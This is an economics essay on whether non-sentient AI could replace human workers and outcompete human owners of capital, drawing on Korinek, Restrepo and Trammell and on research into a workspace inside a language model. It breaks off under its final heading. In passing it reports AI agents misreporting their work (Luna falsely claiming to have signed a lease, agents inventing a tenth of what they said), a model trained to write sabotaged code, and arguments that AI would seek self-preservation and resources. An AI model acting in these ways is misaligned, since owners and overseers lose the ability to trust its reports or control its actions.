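# Could AI without sentience displace human labour and outcompete human owners of capital?

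## The question and the economics it needs

Some economists and AI researchers think that AI could leave people with little economic role, first as workers and then also as owners. With enough computing power and skill at reaching goals, AI systems that feel nothing might take over most paid work. Owning shares, land or machines might not protect people from the consequences, because the same systems could come to own or control those assets. One can accept either claim and reject the other, as the example of an imaginary firm shows.

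### One firm, without its staff and then without its managers

A company handles insurance claims and takes in $10 million a year. It pays $6 million to 60 clerks, $1 million to five managers and $2 million for premises and supplies. The owner keeps the remaining $1 million. Economists call her the residual claimant because she gets what is left after everyone else is paid.

She then replaces the clerks with software that costs $2 million a year. Of the $6 million that used to go to clerks, $2 million now goes to an AI company (and on to its chip suppliers, power company and shareholders). The other $4 million goes to the owner, who now makes $5 million. The managers still make most of the decisions, such as which claims to contest, what to charge and whom to buy from.

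Next she replaces the managers with software that costs another $200,000 a year, and her income rises to $5.8 million. The software now makes decisions too, setting fees and picking suppliers, and sends her a monthly summary. She can overrule it or switch it off. But she can check only a small part of what it does, and if her rivals run their firms the same way, she may not be able to afford human managers to check more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that this step will come to seem inevitable, even if no one wants to give up authority, because a firm that refuses it falls behind at once.

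She won't make $5.8 million for long, either. Rivals will buy the same software and cut their fees until most of the saving goes to customers and to the owners of whatever is still scarce, perhaps chips or electricity.

Small experiments in 2026 have put AI in management roles. At Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, an AI agent (software that takes actions towards a goal) called Luna handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Luna chose two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) reports that their formal employer is Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, which guarantees their pay. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* recounts that Luna also wrongly claimed to have signed the lease, which legally required a human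 notary. Luna therefore makes many of the shop's decisions, but a company with humans behind it is responsible for the wages and contracts.

A startup called Skyfall AI wants to buy a small online business for up to $1 million and let its AI run most of it, as Gil reported in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (2026). HurumoAI, which the journalist Evan Ratliff set up with AI agents in most senior posts, had made no money by May 2026. Ratliff estimated that the agents made up a tenth of what they told him, Rock-Torcivia writes in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (2026). These cases show what an AI-run firm looks like, but not that it can beat one with human managers.

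### Sentience, skill and computing power

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, distinguish it from consciousness, which requires only that there is something it is like to be the creature. A being that saw colours but never liked or disliked anything would be conscious without being sentient. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), capacities such as finding one's way around or working out what somebody else believes could in principle exist without either.

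Nobody can say with confidence whether a given AI system is conscious, and therefore whether it is sentient, as *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out. "Non-sentient AI" is therefore an assumption, made to examine what would follow for wages and wealth if AI systems felt nothing, however capable they were. Whether any real system fits that description is an open question. How people ought to treat such a system is also open, because *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) allows that some kinds of agency might give it moral standing even without consciousness.

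The economic argument depends on optimisation ability, which is skill at finding actions that score highly on a given objective, such as profit. A program that tests ten thousand fee schedules on a model of a firm's customers and picks the most profitable one has some of this skill, and it doesn't need a view on why profit is worth having. People usually call the skill intelligence when it extends to many kinds of task. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of researchers and the public, describes intelligence as being "capable of achieving goals in a wide variety of environments" and lists it separately from the capacity for pleasure and pain.

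Agency also differs from autonomy, and the difference matters for ownership. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines agency as the capacity to act intentionally, with "intention" read loosely enough to cover software, and autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement. Software that can pay claims, hire lawyers and move money, but needs a signature each time, has a lot of agency and little autonomy. A simple program that answers letters all night unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats autonomy as one part of agency, along with efficacy (how much the system can change its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and its generality, and warns that whoever a fully autonomous system works for loses control of it. On either account, an owner can withhold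 autonomy, and the worry is how much she would lose by doing so.

Compute is the number of calculations that the available chips can perform per unit of time. An economist can treat it as an input, like machine-hours in a factory. Developers can use it for a model's initial training, for later rounds of training, or to let the system work longer on a problem when it is used. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar credit much of the recent progress in AI to using more compute in all three ways. More chips also allow more copies of the same system to work at once.

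### What workers and machines earn

Labour is the work people do. Capital is the stock of things people have made to produce other things, such as buildings, vehicles, software and chips. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs unchanged. In a competitive market, this sets the input's price. Suppose one more clerk would bring the claims firm an extra $100,000 a year and clerks earn $80,000. Rival firms can offer more and still gain from the hire, so they bid the wage up until it is near $100,000. If clerks earn $120,000, the firm saves money by letting one go. The same bidding sets the rent of a machine. Unions, minimum wages and a lack of competing employers can keep pay some way from the marginal product, but competition pulls it closer.

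The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to people for their work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of productive assets. In a standard textbook model, workers and capital are each paid their marginal product, which is the output added by one more unit. Let output be Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is capital and L is labour. With 100 units of each, output is 100. One more worker adds about 0.6, so each worker earns 0.6 and all 100 earn 60. One more unit of capital adds about 0.4, so capital gets the other 40. The labour share is then 60%, roughly what it has been in America for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

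Two economists, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, add a machine that can do everything a worker can, so that the economy's labour is the sum of people and machines. Put 100 such machines into the example and leave the old capital as it was:

| | Before | After 100 machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 152 |
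| Wages of the 100 people | 60 | 45 |
| Income of the old capital | 40 | 61 |
| Earnings of the machine workers | none | 45 |
| Labour share (people only) | 60% | 30% |

The figures are rounded. Each machine earns its marginal product, as a person would. But adding machines makes labour more plentiful relative to the old capital, which shifts income from workers to the owners of buildings and equipment, who have done nothing to earn it. The example holds the amount of buildings and equipment fixed. Over time, the higher return would attract investment in more of them, which would push wages back up.

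### Two claims, and three ways to lose

The claim about displacement is that machines do work people used to do for pay, and that wages or jobs suffer. It concerns the row for wages. The claim about owners concerns the rows below it. The machines' 45 goes to whoever owns them, and if people own them all, total human income has risen from 100 to 152. Korinek (2018), in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, reported that in the simplest version of the model, worker-replacing machines can drive the labour share to zero, yet workers need not be worse off. The exception he listed is an economy that also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land. Workers lose in that economy, though a government could tax the landowners' gain and share it out.

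So AI could displace all human labour while human owners of capital still do very well. Conversely, nothing in economics rules out many people working for firms whose profits accumulate under a machine's control. The attendants at Andon Market, for example, have jobs and take instructions from software.

Human owners of capital could be "outcompeted" in several senses. Their share of all wealth might fall. They might lose control over how their assets are used, even if they still legally own them. Or their living standards might fall, so that they can buy less food, housing and heating than before.

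A falling share of wealth doesn't imply falling living standards. Suppose people hold 99% of wealth and AI systems hold 1%. Human wealth grows by 2% a year after inflation, while wealth under AI control grows by 10% because the systems invest better or spend less.

| | Start | After 60 years | After 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wealth | 99 | 325 | 483 |
| Wealth under AI control | 1 | 304 | 2,048 |
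| Human share | 99% | 52% | 19% |

After 80 years people own less than a fifth of all wealth and are nearly five times as rich as at the start. The growth rates are made up, and the gain in people's wealth depends on the assumption that their 2% growth is after inflation. If the AI systems spend their wealth on the same land and energy that people need, prices rise and people's wealth may grow by less than 2% a year in real terms.

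Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Their definition of relative disempowerment combines having a smaller share of wealth with having less control. It's better to treat these separately, because either can happen without the other. A family with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth still controls what happens in its own kitchen, while someone who owns all of a firm's stock may make no decisions about how it runs.

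Kulveit and colleagues think a shrinking human share would be bad even if nobody got poorer, because humanity would lose the ability to steer most of the economy's resources towards its own ends. Someone who cares only about how well people live could accept the outcome in the second table, as long as human wealth keeps rising in real terms. Much of the disagreement about AI and ownership is about whether human wealth would keep rising.

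### Machines as economic agents

The economist Anton Korinek asked roughly this question in a series of talks. The earliest, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), described both humans and machines as entities that absorb resources to maintain themselves and supply work in return, instead of making the usual assumption that humans are agents and machines are objects. It used this description to model competition between them. A later version, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), noted that absorbing resources does not require consciousness.

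Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, applied the idea to the American national accounts. In mid-2018, people absorbed 68% of output as consumption, machines absorbed 18% as investment, and government spending, which he counted as shared, took 17%. (The sum exceeds 100% because the United States imported more than it exported.) He thought the machines' share was far too low, because firms record much of their spending on software and computing as a running cost rather than as investment. The relabelling doesn't show who is in charge, since people make those investments in the hope of a return. But it lets us ask what would happen if the return stopped going to them. By December 2025 the subject had a survey chapter in a handbook on the economics of transformative AI, in which Hadfield and Koh (2025) list open questions about how AI agents might reshape markets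 and what institutions they would need.

### Who owns the machines, and who directs them

In the mildest case, people own and direct the machines. All machine income then goes to people, and the remaining problem is its unequal distribution among them. Korinek observed that legal ownership matters less here than who keeps the surplus. If machines receive only what it costs to maintain them and people keep the rest, we can equally say that humans own the machines or that the machines are "emancipated but broke".

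People may also own machines that they can't direct. The owner of the claims firm is close to this once her managers have gone. Korinek saw large technology companies as a forerunner, because they accumulate wealth and spend heavily on their own growth while their shareholders have very limited control rights. Many of those shareholders have still grown rich, so owners with little control don't necessarily become poor.

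Machines might hold assets themselves. To do this in law would require a legal person, which is an entity that may own property, make contracts and sue. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends "A-corps", companies that have human owners and serve as legal shells for AI agents. It answers the objection that AI systems could end up controlling a large part of the economy by arguing that people would keep the power to vote, regulate and redistribute. It also concedes that an AI's private goal may differ from its owner's. In practice, machines may not need a change in the law to control assets, because an agent that alone holds the passwords to an account controls the money in it, whatever name is on the account.

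Finally, property rights might fail. Korinek distinguished machines that gain resources within the property system, by being more productive or more patient than people, from machines that take resources outside it, by outwitting or overpowering people. He gave computer viruses as an example of the second kind. Korinek and Stiglitz compare humans facing a far more intelligent AI to a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults. They add that property owners have not always been the cleverest people, and that humans can still threaten to turn the computers off while the gap in intelligence is small.

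## Whether economic competition requires sentience

When the owner of the claims firm replaced her clerks, she compared what the software cost with how well it settled claims. Whether it felt anything never came up. The argument that machines without experiences could compete with people generalises from decisions like hers:

1. Buyers pay for performance.
2. A system's performance depends on what it can do, and it can do the work without feeling anything.
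3. A system can gather resources as long as its behaviour steers towards them, whether or not it feels any desire for them.
4. So a system without experiences can compete with people for both work and wealth.

An AI without sentience can therefore compete, but it might still lose, for instance because it costs too much to run. Some buyers would also rather have a human nurse or singer, but someone waiting for an insurance payment mostly wants the money.

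Farm horses are an old example of sentient workers losing out to machines. Korinek described horses and people as living in symbiosis for centuries, until tractors made horses useless in agriculture. Horses can suffer and, as far as anyone knows, tractors can't, but a farmer comparing the cost of ploughing had no financial reason to care about that difference. Pulling a plough takes little intelligence, though, so the example doesn't show whether a machine could run the whole farm without feeling anything.

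### One description for people and machines

Korinek's model, which treats people and machines alike, represents the behaviour of each kind of entity with the same mathematical structure as acting on preferences, and uses a growth function to calculate its numbers in the next period. For example, if a company starts the year with 100 servers, loses a tenth of them to wear and buys 15 more, it ends the year with 105. We can describe such entities by what they tend to choose or by how fast they multiply, and neither description includes a term for feeling. Korinek therefore remarks that absorbing resources does not require consciousness, and claims that an economy run by machines for machines is possible.

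Shulman and Bostrom (2020) similarly argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that digital minds can clearly have preferences if a preference is just part of a convenient explanation of how a goal-directed process behaves. We then don't need to settle first whether they are conscious. On this view, a chess program prefers winning to losing if assuming so helps us predict its moves.

Korinek's description is too broad because it fits almost anything people spend money on. Umbrellas, for example, absorb resources, wear out and increase in number when people buy more of them, but nobody regards them as competitors. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article about his work, defines an intelligent agent more narrowly. It must act autonomously, sense its environment, act on that environment and have a goal. This definition doesn't require feeling.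 However, a system could have all four features and still get all its servers and electricity from people who chose to supply them.

### Corporations, trading programs and computer viruses

A corporation can own land, hire people and outlive its founders, and presumably the corporation itself feels nothing. Korinek grouped corporations with governments, religious institutions and charities, which all absorb resources to maintain and improve themselves. Technology companies spent $20 billion building server farms in 2018, according to the second part of the Darden article.

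Corporations show that an entity can hold wealth without having experiences of its own, but they are a weaker comparison for AI than they first appear. The intelligence inside a corporation has always come from people, who do have experiences. An ordinary company that lost all its staff would stop trading the same day. It also needs directors to sign for it and courts to enforce its contracts, and its shareholders can usually vote to break it up.

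A trading program is better evidence that performance doesn't require feeling. It buys and sells in the same market as human traders and competes for the same profits, with no person involved in individual trades. People still write the program, put up the money and open the account. They keep the profits, so the program owns nothing even if it outperforms every human trader in the market.

Computer viruses gain resources for themselves, in the sense that each new copy takes up storage and processing time that nobody agreed to give it. They do this without anything we would call wanting. But a virus runs on computers that people build, power and repair, and it would disappear along with them. Most viruses also can't do anything that a customer would pay for.

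Some things without feelings hold wealth, some outperform people at a task, and some spread. None of these examples does all three without people, but the argument requires a system that could.

### The case that intelligence needs consciousness

Perhaps machines without experiences can only do narrow or routine work. Consciousness might do something useful in the brain, and general intelligence might depend on it.

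The best-developed version of this objection comes from global workspace theory, which describes the brain as a collection of specialised systems, for vision, movement, language and so on, that mostly work separately and unconsciously. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to all these systems. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that conscious access evolved so that these systems could share information and combine to perform new tasks.

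They cite experiments in which people learn to associate a tone with a puff of air to the eye. People can learn this without being aware of the connection if the tone and puff overlap, but learning requires awareness if a gap of a second or two separates them. In another test, the brain can predict the next sound in a sequence from the previous one even during sleep or coma, but only a conscious person picks up the pattern of the whole sequence. Holding something in mind across a delay and grasping an overall pattern are a large part of what managers do. If those abilities need consciousness, unconscious software might replace the claims clerks but not the managers.

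However, the experiments were about human brains, so they don't show that every possible system must do these things the same way. To multiply 37 by 48 in your head, you have to attend consciously to each step, but a pocket calculator presumably does it without consciousness.

Intelligence might also need consciousness without needing sentience. Shulman and Bostrom note that evolution produced pleasure and pain where they motivated behaviour that helped our ancestors reproduce, so one could argue that these feelings have a function of their own. Engineers can instead make a program favour some actions over others by giving each action a numerical score. A sufficiently rich scoring system might amount to pleasure and pain, but nobody has shown that it must.

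In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues for distinguishing intelligence from consciousness. He takes intelligence, unlike consciousness, to be about what a system can do, so an ant finding its way home across a desert arguably has some intelligence. He grants that consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence, but he thinks the two are plausibly independent, both logically and under the actual laws of nature.

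Seth thinks consciousness depends on being alive, so he considers conscious AI unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Kleiner replies in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. We don't need to settle this disagreement for the economic argument, because it's enough that a machine could be highly capable without being conscious.

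### A dilemma, and a way out of it

Suppose that consciousness has a function that general intelligence needs. If a machine can perform that function without feeling anything, the premise about performance stands. If it can't, any AI capable of doing the managers' jobs would be sentient, but it would still compete with them. Employers might face new costs if the law gave sentient software rights, but that would be a reason to expect less competition from sentient machines than from unfeeling ones.

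Someone who believes general intelligence requires feeling can consistently add that only living things can feel. No machine would then ever have general intelligence, and some work would stay with people. Seth doesn't hold this position, since he thinks intelligence and consciousness are probably independent.

The objection that economic competition requires sentience also implies a prediction about what machines will be able to do, which we can check without a theory of consciousness. If software comes to manage firms as well as people do, then either the software feels something or managing firms doesn't require feeling.

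### A workspace inside a language model

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, reported evidence that bears on this escape (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). They looked for something like a global workspace inside Claude, mainly in Sonnet 4.5. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they estimated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that word later, averaging over a thousand sample texts. A pattern can be active without its word appearing in the output. They call these patterns together the J-space.

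The researchers then edited the patterns to see what would change. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model normally answers 8. The pattern for "spider" is active before it answers, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, as we would expect if several processes draw on one shared store.

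Other abilities didn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that with the J-space removed, the model could still speak fluently and extract facts from a text, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. This split resembles the one in people between conscious thought and automatic processing. Nobody designed it into the model, and it was present before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

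The evidence has limits. Anthropic was studying its own product, though Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of language models, replicated some of the findings on another model. In a separate commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that the model has a privileged set of representations but aren't convinced that these form a single workspace. The patterns might become available and affect the rest of the model through several unrelated mechanisms.

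Even a perfect match with the theory wouldn't settle whether the model feels anything. The experiments concern access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action, rather than phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience. Dehaene and Naccache think the notion of phenomenal consciousness will dissolve once we understand access consciousness in enough detail. They see many ingredients of consciousness in Claude, but also large differences, such as its lack of a body. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position. Researchers built these theories to explain why some human brain states are conscious and others aren't, so the theories may leave out conditions that every human brain meets and a computer doesn't, such as being made of living cells.

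Sentience would require more than consciousness. Butlin and his co-authors point out that thinking something is bad does not itself feel bad. The J-space consists of patterns tied to words, so even if its contents are conscious, they may be more like thoughts than pains.

However, the finding counts against the view that machines can't perform the function at all. Software running on ordinary chips seems to perform at least part of the function that the theory assigns to consciousness, and it does so in the kind of reasoning that an employer would pay for. Whether the software feels anything affects which side of the dilemma it falls on, but the economic conclusion is the same on both sides.

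### Why a machine would accumulate anything

Another objection is mistaken if something can accumulate money without wanting anything, as trees suggest is possible. Trees compete for light by growing taller than their neighbours, and most people think they do it without wanting anything. Natural selection favoured the trees whose growth happened to secure more light.

People can give software its objective. If the owner of the claims firm wants money and sets a program to maximise the balance in the company's account, the program will favour whatever fees and suppliers raise the balance, even if it has no desire for money itself.

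Korinek repeats a stronger claim from Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the risks of AI. They argue that a sufficiently intelligent entity will try to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources without limit, whatever its final goal, because these things help with almost any goal. The claim seems too strong to cover every goal. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that only wants somebody to press a particular red button at least once. It might gather some resources to make sure this happens, but it has little use for a growing fortune. Companies, however, are likely to ask AI for profit, and there is always more profit to make.

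The reply that AI can compete by pursuing assigned objectives also assumes that those objectives last. A program that maximises an account balance until Friday and then stops won't become a rival to human owners of capital. For a system to accumulate wealth over decades, its objective has to carry over from task to task and through copies and updates, and anyone with the power to change it has to leave it unchanged. Today's language models don't preserve an objective by themselves. Dehaene and Naccache note that a conversation leaves no lasting change in the model's connections, so any continuity has to come from elsewhere, such as saved notes or other software that keeps restarting the model with the same instruction.

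The evidence on how firmly trained preferences guide a model is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer, committing it to the option it had rejected, and in 88% of cases it went on to argue for that option. When they instead started its answer with a factual error, or with a choice that plainly didn't fit the person it was describing, it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time. So the model's preferences affected its output much less than its knowledge did. But continuing an answer that someone else has started is very different from running a business for a year.

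Another test suggests that tendencies can be more persistent. The same researchers examined a model that colleagues had deliberately trained to write sabotaged code. Patterns for words such as "secretly" and "fraud" were active as it began to answer ordinary requests, even though its output looked unremarkable. Training can evidently leave a tendency in place across many tasks, but further training can also change a model's tendencies. When the researchers trained a smaller Claude model to give principled answers to questions about its conduct, its average dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07 (where 1 is an outright lie), even though they hadn't trained it on that behaviour directly. Whoever controls the training therefore has considerable influence over which tendencies survive.

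Capital can accumulate without any one system having a lasting goal. Suppose 100 investment programs each start with $1 million and earn 7% a year. Ninety pay out all their earnings and ten reinvest everything. After 40 years the ten hold about $150 million of the $240 million total, only because they follow a different rule. But those ten accounts have owners, and the result depends on none of them withdrawing the money to spend it during those 40 years.

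### Whether machine consumption is anyone's welfare

Sentience matters much more to whether the outcome is good. We usually count consumption as a benefit because someone is better off for it. If machines that felt nothing used 90% of everything produced, output could be enormous while only a small part of it improved anyone's life. Some of the machines' share might still help people, for instance if it ran computers that designed medicines. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined the extreme case of a society with astonishing technology and wealth but nobody there to benefit, and compared it to a Disneyland without children.

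Some people would not call that society empty. Butlin and his co-authors discuss the view that access consciousness might be enough for a being to matter morally, and list agency as another possible basis. On either view, machines that felt nothing could still have interests that matter morally.

If the machines were sentient, people who lost out to them would be poorer and might also have the weaker moral claim to the remaining resources. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds might get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. They consider a case in which the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. They write that, in a shortage, this would be a powerful argument for giving the energy to the digital minds.

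## How computing power replaces labour and limits wages

Suppose software could do every job in the economy. Many people would expect wages to fall to almost nothing, because nobody would pay a person $20 an hour for work that a machine does for a few cents of electricity. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, disagrees. In his basic model wages stop growing but stay above zero, and workers as a group earn at least as much as they would in a world with no computers. However, their share of total income shrinks towards nothing, and the rest goes to whoever owns the computers. (Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

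### What it takes to replace a person

Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of tasks. One person does one unit of a task in a day, say, and a computer can do the same amount by using α (alpha) units of compute. If L people work on a task and q units of compute also go into it, the amount of work done, X, is

X = L + q/α

If matching one person's work takes five units of compute (α = 5), ten people and 100 units of compute do 10 + 20 = 30 units of work. For a task that no software can do, α is infinite.

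He then makes two assumptions. The first is that we develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with a finite amount of compute. This includes physical work, because he assumes computers can control machines where necessary, and work such as therapy, because he assumes enough extra compute can make up for a missing human touch. Some tasks could still need so much compute that using AGI for them would be wasteful. The second assumption is that the total amount of compute, Q, grows without limit.

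Firms combine all this work into output, Y. Restrepo allows almost any way of combining it, as long as doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output (constant returns to scale).

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

A task is a bottleneck if holding fixed the total amount done by people and machines would either eventually stop output from growing or make the task's value rise without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of it stays fixed, without its price rising without limit. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work as examples, and thinks academic economics may be one too. These are guesses, because the boundary depends on what people in the future want and what alternatives they have.

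Compute eventually gets used in every bottleneck. If only people produced energy, for example, its supply would stay fixed because the number of people is fixed. As everything else grew, each extra unit of energy would become more valuable, until it was worth more than anything else α units of compute could produce. A firm could then profit by moving compute into energy production. People might keep working there alongside the machines, but energy production would no longer depend on them.

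The same argument doesn't work for supplementary tasks, because the value of an extra unit may never get high enough to justify the compute. People may therefore always be the only ones who do some of these tasks.

AI may not have to master every task for growth to stop depending on people. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, point out that AI only needs to do some set of tasks that can sustain growth by itself. Professional athletes, for example, could keep their jobs in such an economy without limiting growth.

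### What a worker earns

Once computers do some of every task, a person who does one unit of work frees α units of compute for use elsewhere. We can therefore express people's work in units of compute and add it to the machines'. If all work is a bottleneck, total output settles at

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s) × H(s))

Here s is a skill, such as nursing or bricklaying, and H(s) is the number of people who have it. CEU(s), short for compute-equivalent units, is the amount of compute needed to replace one of those people at whichever of their tasks takes the most compute. The Σ adds up the result for every skill. A is the extra output from one more unit of compute. Since a worker with skill s adds as much output as CEU(s) units of compute would, a competitive market pays that worker A × CEU(s).

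Take 100 workers who are each worth one unit of compute, and let A = 1:

| Compute (Q) | Total output | Wage per worker | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1 | 100 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

Output grows about fiftyfold from the top row to the bottom, but workers can buy exactly as much as before. The owners of compute receive all of the increase.

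This limit also applies to supplementary work. If people in a human-only job earned more than A × CEU(s), firms would save money by using compute instead. The people who do this work haven't been replaced because they earn less than that. Restrepo thinks much of today's work might survive this way, which would provide steady jobs but not rising pay.

### How much compute there is

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations per second. All the world's computers together could perform about 10^15 in 1980 and 10^18 in 2007, and can perform about 10^21 today. One estimate of what is possible in the long run is 10^54.

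By these figures, today's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, and there are about eight billion people. Compute would have to grow by a factor of 8 million to 800 million for the labour share to fall to 1%, as in the bottom row of the table. That would take 60 to 80 years at the pace of 1980 to 2007, when compute grew a thousandfold, though growth has been faster since. If compute reached 10^54, the labour share would be effectively zero.

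I wouldn't rely much on these dates, because the amount of compute in a brain may be a poor guide to the amount that software needs to replace a human worker.

Korinek and Suh (2024) write in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that a computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. But a machine needs a lot of computation to walk over rough ground, which people find easy.

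### Bread, wine and comparative advantage

The economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage seems to offer people a better outcome. Two countries can both gain from trade if each concentrates on what it gives up least to produce, even when one is better at everything. Perhaps people and AI would divide work the same way, with some always left for people. In *We Won't Be Missed*, the slides for his paper, Restrepo asks why AI shouldn't make the bread while humans make the wine.

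Suppose a meal consists of one loaf and one glass of wine. A person can make one loaf or one glass a day. Software needs one unit of compute for a loaf and two for a glass. Without computers, 100 people make 50 loaves and 50 glasses a day, so each earns half a meal.

If we now add 100 units of compute, software makes 100 loaves and people make 100 glasses of wine, enough for 100 meals. Ricardo's principle suggests this division of labour. But with 10,000 units of compute, the same division would produce 10,000 loaves and still only 100 glasses, enough for 100 meals. If software makes wine too, it can produce 3,400 loaves and 3,300 glasses. With the 100 glasses people make, that is enough for 3,400 meals.

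Comparative advantage explains why people work in winemaking, since a person saves two units of compute by making wine and only one by making bread, but it doesn't keep software out of winemaking. It also explains why people still earn something, because the compute they free has other uses. A meal takes three units of compute to produce, so somebody who saves two units earns two-thirds of a meal. (In Restrepo's formula, A is 1/3 and CEU is 2.)

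Together, the 100 workers earn about 67 of the 3,400 meals, or 2%. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but not how they divide the gains. It also warns that the wage floor will drop if compute becomes cheap enough.

That warning needs a qualification, because the wage depends on how much compute a worker's task takes relative to other tasks. If better software halves the compute needed for both bread and wine, people save half as much compute as before, but each unit of compute makes twice as many meals, so the wage stays at two-thirds of a meal. If only winemaking improves, so that a glass takes one unit, the wage falls to half a meal, which is what people earned without computers. It can't fall further in this example, because both tasks now take the same amount of compute and people have no comparative advantage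 left.

### Why workers as a group don't lose

Restrepo proves that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, total wages with AI are at least as high as they would be without it. If 1% of workers, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would make 1% of what the old economy made. The rest of the economy would lose their marginal product, which equals their wages. A competitive economy already arranges its work to produce as much as possible, so the move can't raise total output. These workers must therefore already earn at least as much as they could make in the zone, and so at least 1% of the old economy's total wages.

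The guarantee covers the sum of wages. Translators could lose most of their pay if plumbers gained enough to make up for it.

It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, people in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for them, and the proof fails. This is why 100 machine workers cut people's total pay from 60 to 45 in the earlier example, where the amount of buildings and equipment was fixed. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of these inputs, that wages plus the income from land and other scarce inputs still couldn't fall, and that people own those inputs just as they own their labour. But a floor on that combined income helps people only if they keep owning the inputs, and it does little for a worker who owns no land.

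Thompson and colleagues also doubt the assumption of constant returns, because rare earth minerals might limit growth whatever AI can do. And as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things like healthcare, education and entertainment, rather than buying proportionally more of everything.

Their objection about the starting point seems more serious to me than the one about minerals.

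Restrepo compares the AI economy with one that has no compute, whereas today's workers already benefit from partial automation. Thompson and colleagues say it's unclear whether those workers would gain from full automation.

The bread and wine economy shows how workers could lose. Suppose there are 10,000 units of compute, but software can only make bread. Bread is practically free, all 100 people make wine, and each earns a whole meal. Then somebody discovers how to make a glass of wine with two units of compute. Output rises from 100 meals to 3,400, but the wage falls by a third, to two-thirds of a meal. That is still more than the half meal workers would earn without computers, as the proof requires.

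### When investors find a better use for their money

The earlier *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about technology in general. It shows that, under assumptions Caselli and Manning consider plausible, average wages rise if investment goods such as machines get cheaper relative to consumer goods. They say the data support this condition.

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, describes how AI could lower wages even with constant returns to scale and no shortage of land. Most people's wages depend partly on the equipment they work with, and investors could move their money from that equipment to machines that need no workers.

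For example, suppose a worker with 100 units of equipment produces 10 units of output a year. The worker earns 5 of these, and the owners of the equipment earn the other 5, or 0.05 per unit of equipment. Output rises with the square root of equipment, so a worker with a quarter as much equipment produces half as much. Fully automated factories then start to offer investors 0.10 per unit of equipment. Investors let workers' equipment wear out without replacing it until what remains also earns 0.10 per unit, which happens at 25 units per worker. Each worker then produces 5 units of output and earns 2.5, half the original wage.

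Restrepo's proof guarantees only that wages won't fall below those in an economy that has human skill alone. A worker in this example produces nothing without equipment, so wages could fall almost to zero without contradicting the proof. Trammell points out that wages can rise if the equipment that helps people improves as fast as the machines that work alone, but he doesn't say which outcome is more likely.

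### Short of chips or short of algorithms

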